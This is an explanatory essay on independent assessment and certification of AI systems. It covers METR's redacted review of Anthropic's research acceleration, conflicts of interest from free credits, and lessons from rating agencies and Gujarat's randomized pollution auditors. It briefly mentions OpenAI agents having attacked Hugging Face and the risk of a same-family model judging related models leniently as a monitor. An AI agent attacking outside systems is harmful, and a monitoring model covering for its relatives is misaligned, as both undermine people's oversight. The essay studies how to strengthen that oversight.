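METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company for just over eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

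Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

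A confidential assessment can still be useful. Bank supervisors don't publish a bank's trading positions, and they keep many of their findings confidential, but they can restrict the bank's model if they find something alarming. METR can only publish its findings, so a redaction can keep evidence from everyone who has the power to act on it.

The access changed what METR could conclude. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the factor below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Calling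 this less than two was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's previous report in May and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

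### Free credits and the next invitation

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. OpenAI contributed more to METR's earlier investigation of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Stan reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

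A model from that family might judge related models' behaviour too leniently, or miss the same things they missed. METR could check for this by giving a sample of the transcripts to another developer's model and to human readers. OpenAI's credits also give the company some influence over how thoroughly outsiders can examine it, because without them METR would have had to find another $400,000 or run a smaller investigation. The credits are a weaker inducement than a fee, though, since they cost OpenAI less than their list price and METR can't spend them on salaries.

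METR's published record doesn't suggest that it goes easy on the companies that help it. It criticised two Anthropic reports in one year and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. It is harder to judge what happens before an assessment begins, since a developer that expects a bad review need not invite anyone. METR also acknowledged in 2025, after a review of a different Anthropic report, that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. A certifier whose approval decided whether a product could go on sale would have to assume that some developers would try to game its reviews.

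### Rating agencies and the customers who chose them

Credit rating agencies offer a long record of paid certification. They had official recognition, experienced analysts and decades-old reputations. The banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by the commission that the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that Moody's rated about 30 mortgage-related securities AAA every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year.

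The downgrades don't prove that the fees were to blame. UBS's own analysts also expected AAA securities to hold up, and they had no rating fees to protect. Better evidence comes from 1970 to 1974, when Moody's charged bond issuers but Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors for its ratings of company bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average until S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose and the difference disappeared.

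Issuers could also shop around for favorable ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz found in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later. An issuer might stop at one rating because that agency had rated the security favorably, or because other agencies had rated it lower.

Official recognition did little to prevent this. In 2006 Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power to register and inspect rating agencies, but barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings or methods. The SEC could discipline an agency that broke its own procedures but not one whose procedures were bad. California's SB 813 is better on this point because it requires the state to consider whether an auditor has the expertise to assess risks, and to plan how to remove auditors that fall short.

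After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign a credit rating agency to each new structured security, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final 2010 law replaced this with a study, and the SEC never introduced the system. Issuers still pay most of the agencies' fees.

### A random choice of auditor in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat tested such a system on factory pollution. Large polluting plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Gujarat already certified the auditors and limited how many plants each could audit, but the plants chose and paid them.

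Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of their measurements, usually within a few weeks. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

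Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The engineers found that 59% did, so the auditors must have wrongly passed at least 52 of every 100 plants. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one. They had the same staff, instruments and training in both cases, so lack of skill can't explain the false readings. Plants cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations when they faced honest auditors. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

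The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got nearly all of them together. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, since a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading, whereas no instrument can measure the risk that an AI model will help someone cause a catastrophe.

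For ordinary deployments, though, the comparison is close. If thousands of companies wanted approval for payments agents, a supervisor could assign certifiers at random, collect a standard fee from each company and pay the certifiers itself. It could then check the certifiers' results by testing the agents again with a second set of forged invoices. Random assignment would help much less with the leading developers, because there are only about five of them and there might be only two or three qualified assessors to choose from. Central payment and repeat tests would still work.

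### Licences, repeat tests and lawsuits

A supervisor can check a certifier by retesting some of the systems the certifier has approved. If one in ten of those approvals is wrong, retesting 20 chosen at random gives the supervisor an 88% chance of finding at least one system that should have failed. If only one in 50 is wrong, the supervisor needs to retest about 100 for a similar chance.

Even a careful certifier will make some mistakes, so the supervisor shouldn't revoke its licence over one bad approval. As with VaR exceptions, the supervisor would have to balance the risk of punishing good certifiers for bad luck against the risk of tolerating bad ones. It could use similar zones, with more retests after a few wrong approvals and suspension after many. But retests only reveal faults that the supervisor's own tests can detect, so if everyone's tests miss a new kind of fraud, every certifier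 will look competent.

The threat of losing a licence is strong only if the supervisor is willing to carry it out. Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron, as proof that one scandal can destroy an auditor. But investors had relied on Andersen's approval for years before it collapsed. If there were only three AI certifiers, closing one might leave hundreds of agents without a valid certificate, so a supervisor would be tempted to accept an apology and let the certifier keep its licence.

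Lawsuits are another check. In 2015, seven years after the crash, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US government and several states over its pre-crisis ratings. A small certifier couldn't pay anything like that. Suppose it has €2 million and has approved one AI model for 10,000 companies, each of which loses €30,000 when the model fails. The money would run out after 66 claims. Once the potential claims exceed what the certifier can pay, raising them further gives it no more reason to be careful, just as a penalty doesn't deter a bank that is already failing.

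Requiring certifiers to carry insurance would help, because insurers would have their own reasons to examine them. But if a certifier were liable for every failure, it might refuse to approve anything unusual, or charge more than most companies could afford. A fairer rule would make the certifier pay for harm caused by its careless testing and leave the developer liable for the rest. A certificate alone should not exempt the developer from liability, and the Institute for Security and Technology likewise argues against a blanket exemption.

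### The cost and the shortage of assessors

Certification can easily cost more than it saves. If the payments agent saves a clerk 50 hours a month and the clerk costs €25 an hour, the company saves €15,000 a year, so it would be foolish to pay a certifier €20,000 a year for permission. If 10,000 companies shared a €2 million assessment of the underlying model, each would pay €200, plus the cost of a brief check of its own tools and limits. However, they would all depend on the same assessment.

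The public cost looks modest compared with the size of the industry. The think tank IFP recommends that CAISI receive at least $84 million a year. A levy of that size, split among about five leading developers, would cost each about $17 million. California's agency estimated that running an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

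Qualified evaluators are harder to find than funding. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year of skilled work to answer one question about one company, and the answer was still uncertain. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for independent outside evaluators but exempts developers that have searched for qualified ones and found none.

A shortage of experts could count against either private or government assessors. Private firms can pay more than governments and may hire faster. But if there are only enough experts for one good team, dividing them among competing firms wastes them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with roughly five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. That seems right for the most capable models, but it doesn't extend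 to the thousands of companies that use them, because no single agency could examine each of them.

Some opponents think even licensing is premature. At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, so a register of auditors would make inconsistent work look credible and "breed distrust". Transparency Coalition's chief executive replied that businesses couldn't function without audited accounts, and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI, Citizen Portal reports. The comparison is incomplete because accountants already agree on what a correct set of accounts looks like. Still, standards for AI are unlikely to appear unless people try to audit something. SB 813 takes a more sensible approach by having the state work out criteria before any auditor can claim the title.

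### Capture and false reassurance

Certifiers may come to think like the companies they examine, particularly if they hope to work for them. Barring auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it would have reduced this risk with few drawbacks, and California could still add such a ban. Public authorities face the same pressure. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own employees, and the FSA neglected Northern Rock even though the bank hadn't chosen its supervisor. Replacing private certifiers with officials therefore removes the fear of losing a client but not the other reasons for being lenient. However, officials must answer to legislators, who got the FSA to explain its failure in public.

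California's agency also involves the industry in its work. SB 813 requires the working groups that help write the agency's standards to include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Without those engineers, the standards might be naive. Competitors also have some reason to expose one another's shortcuts, though they share an interest in tests that all of them can pass.

A certificate can also make people less careful. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and notice different risks, but warns that it is still notoriously hard to build tests that measure what they are meant to. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most. Even an honest, well-paid certifier would approve dangerous systems if its test were bad, and customers would then trust those systems more than if nobody had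 assessed them.

To prevent this, SB 813 requires the agency to publish a notice that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any AI system, but few customers will read it. Desai's suggestion that reports state their scope, limits and findings is more practical. A certificate for the payments agent could name the model version, the €500 limit, the tests it passed and the date the approval expires. But a company that chooses its own certifier might prefer one that offers a simple badge.
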